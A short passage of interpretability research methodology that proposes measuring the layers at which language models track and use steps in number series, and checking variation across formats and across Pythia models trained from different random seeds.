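Comparing depth across models requires at least three measurements in each: the layer where the previous number arrives, the first layer where swapping the step changes the prediction correctly, and the layer where a later position reads the step. These events could occur in the same order in two models even if one completes them in the first third of its layers and the other in the middle.

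Differences between model families have to be compared with the variation within a single model. Measuring that variation requires repeating the circuit search on new number series, changing the format from commas to spaces or sentences, and testing whether a circuit found in one format works in another. It also requires repeating the search on copies of the same model trained from different random starts. Researchers have already trained Pythia models from nine random starts, so this part could begin without new training.
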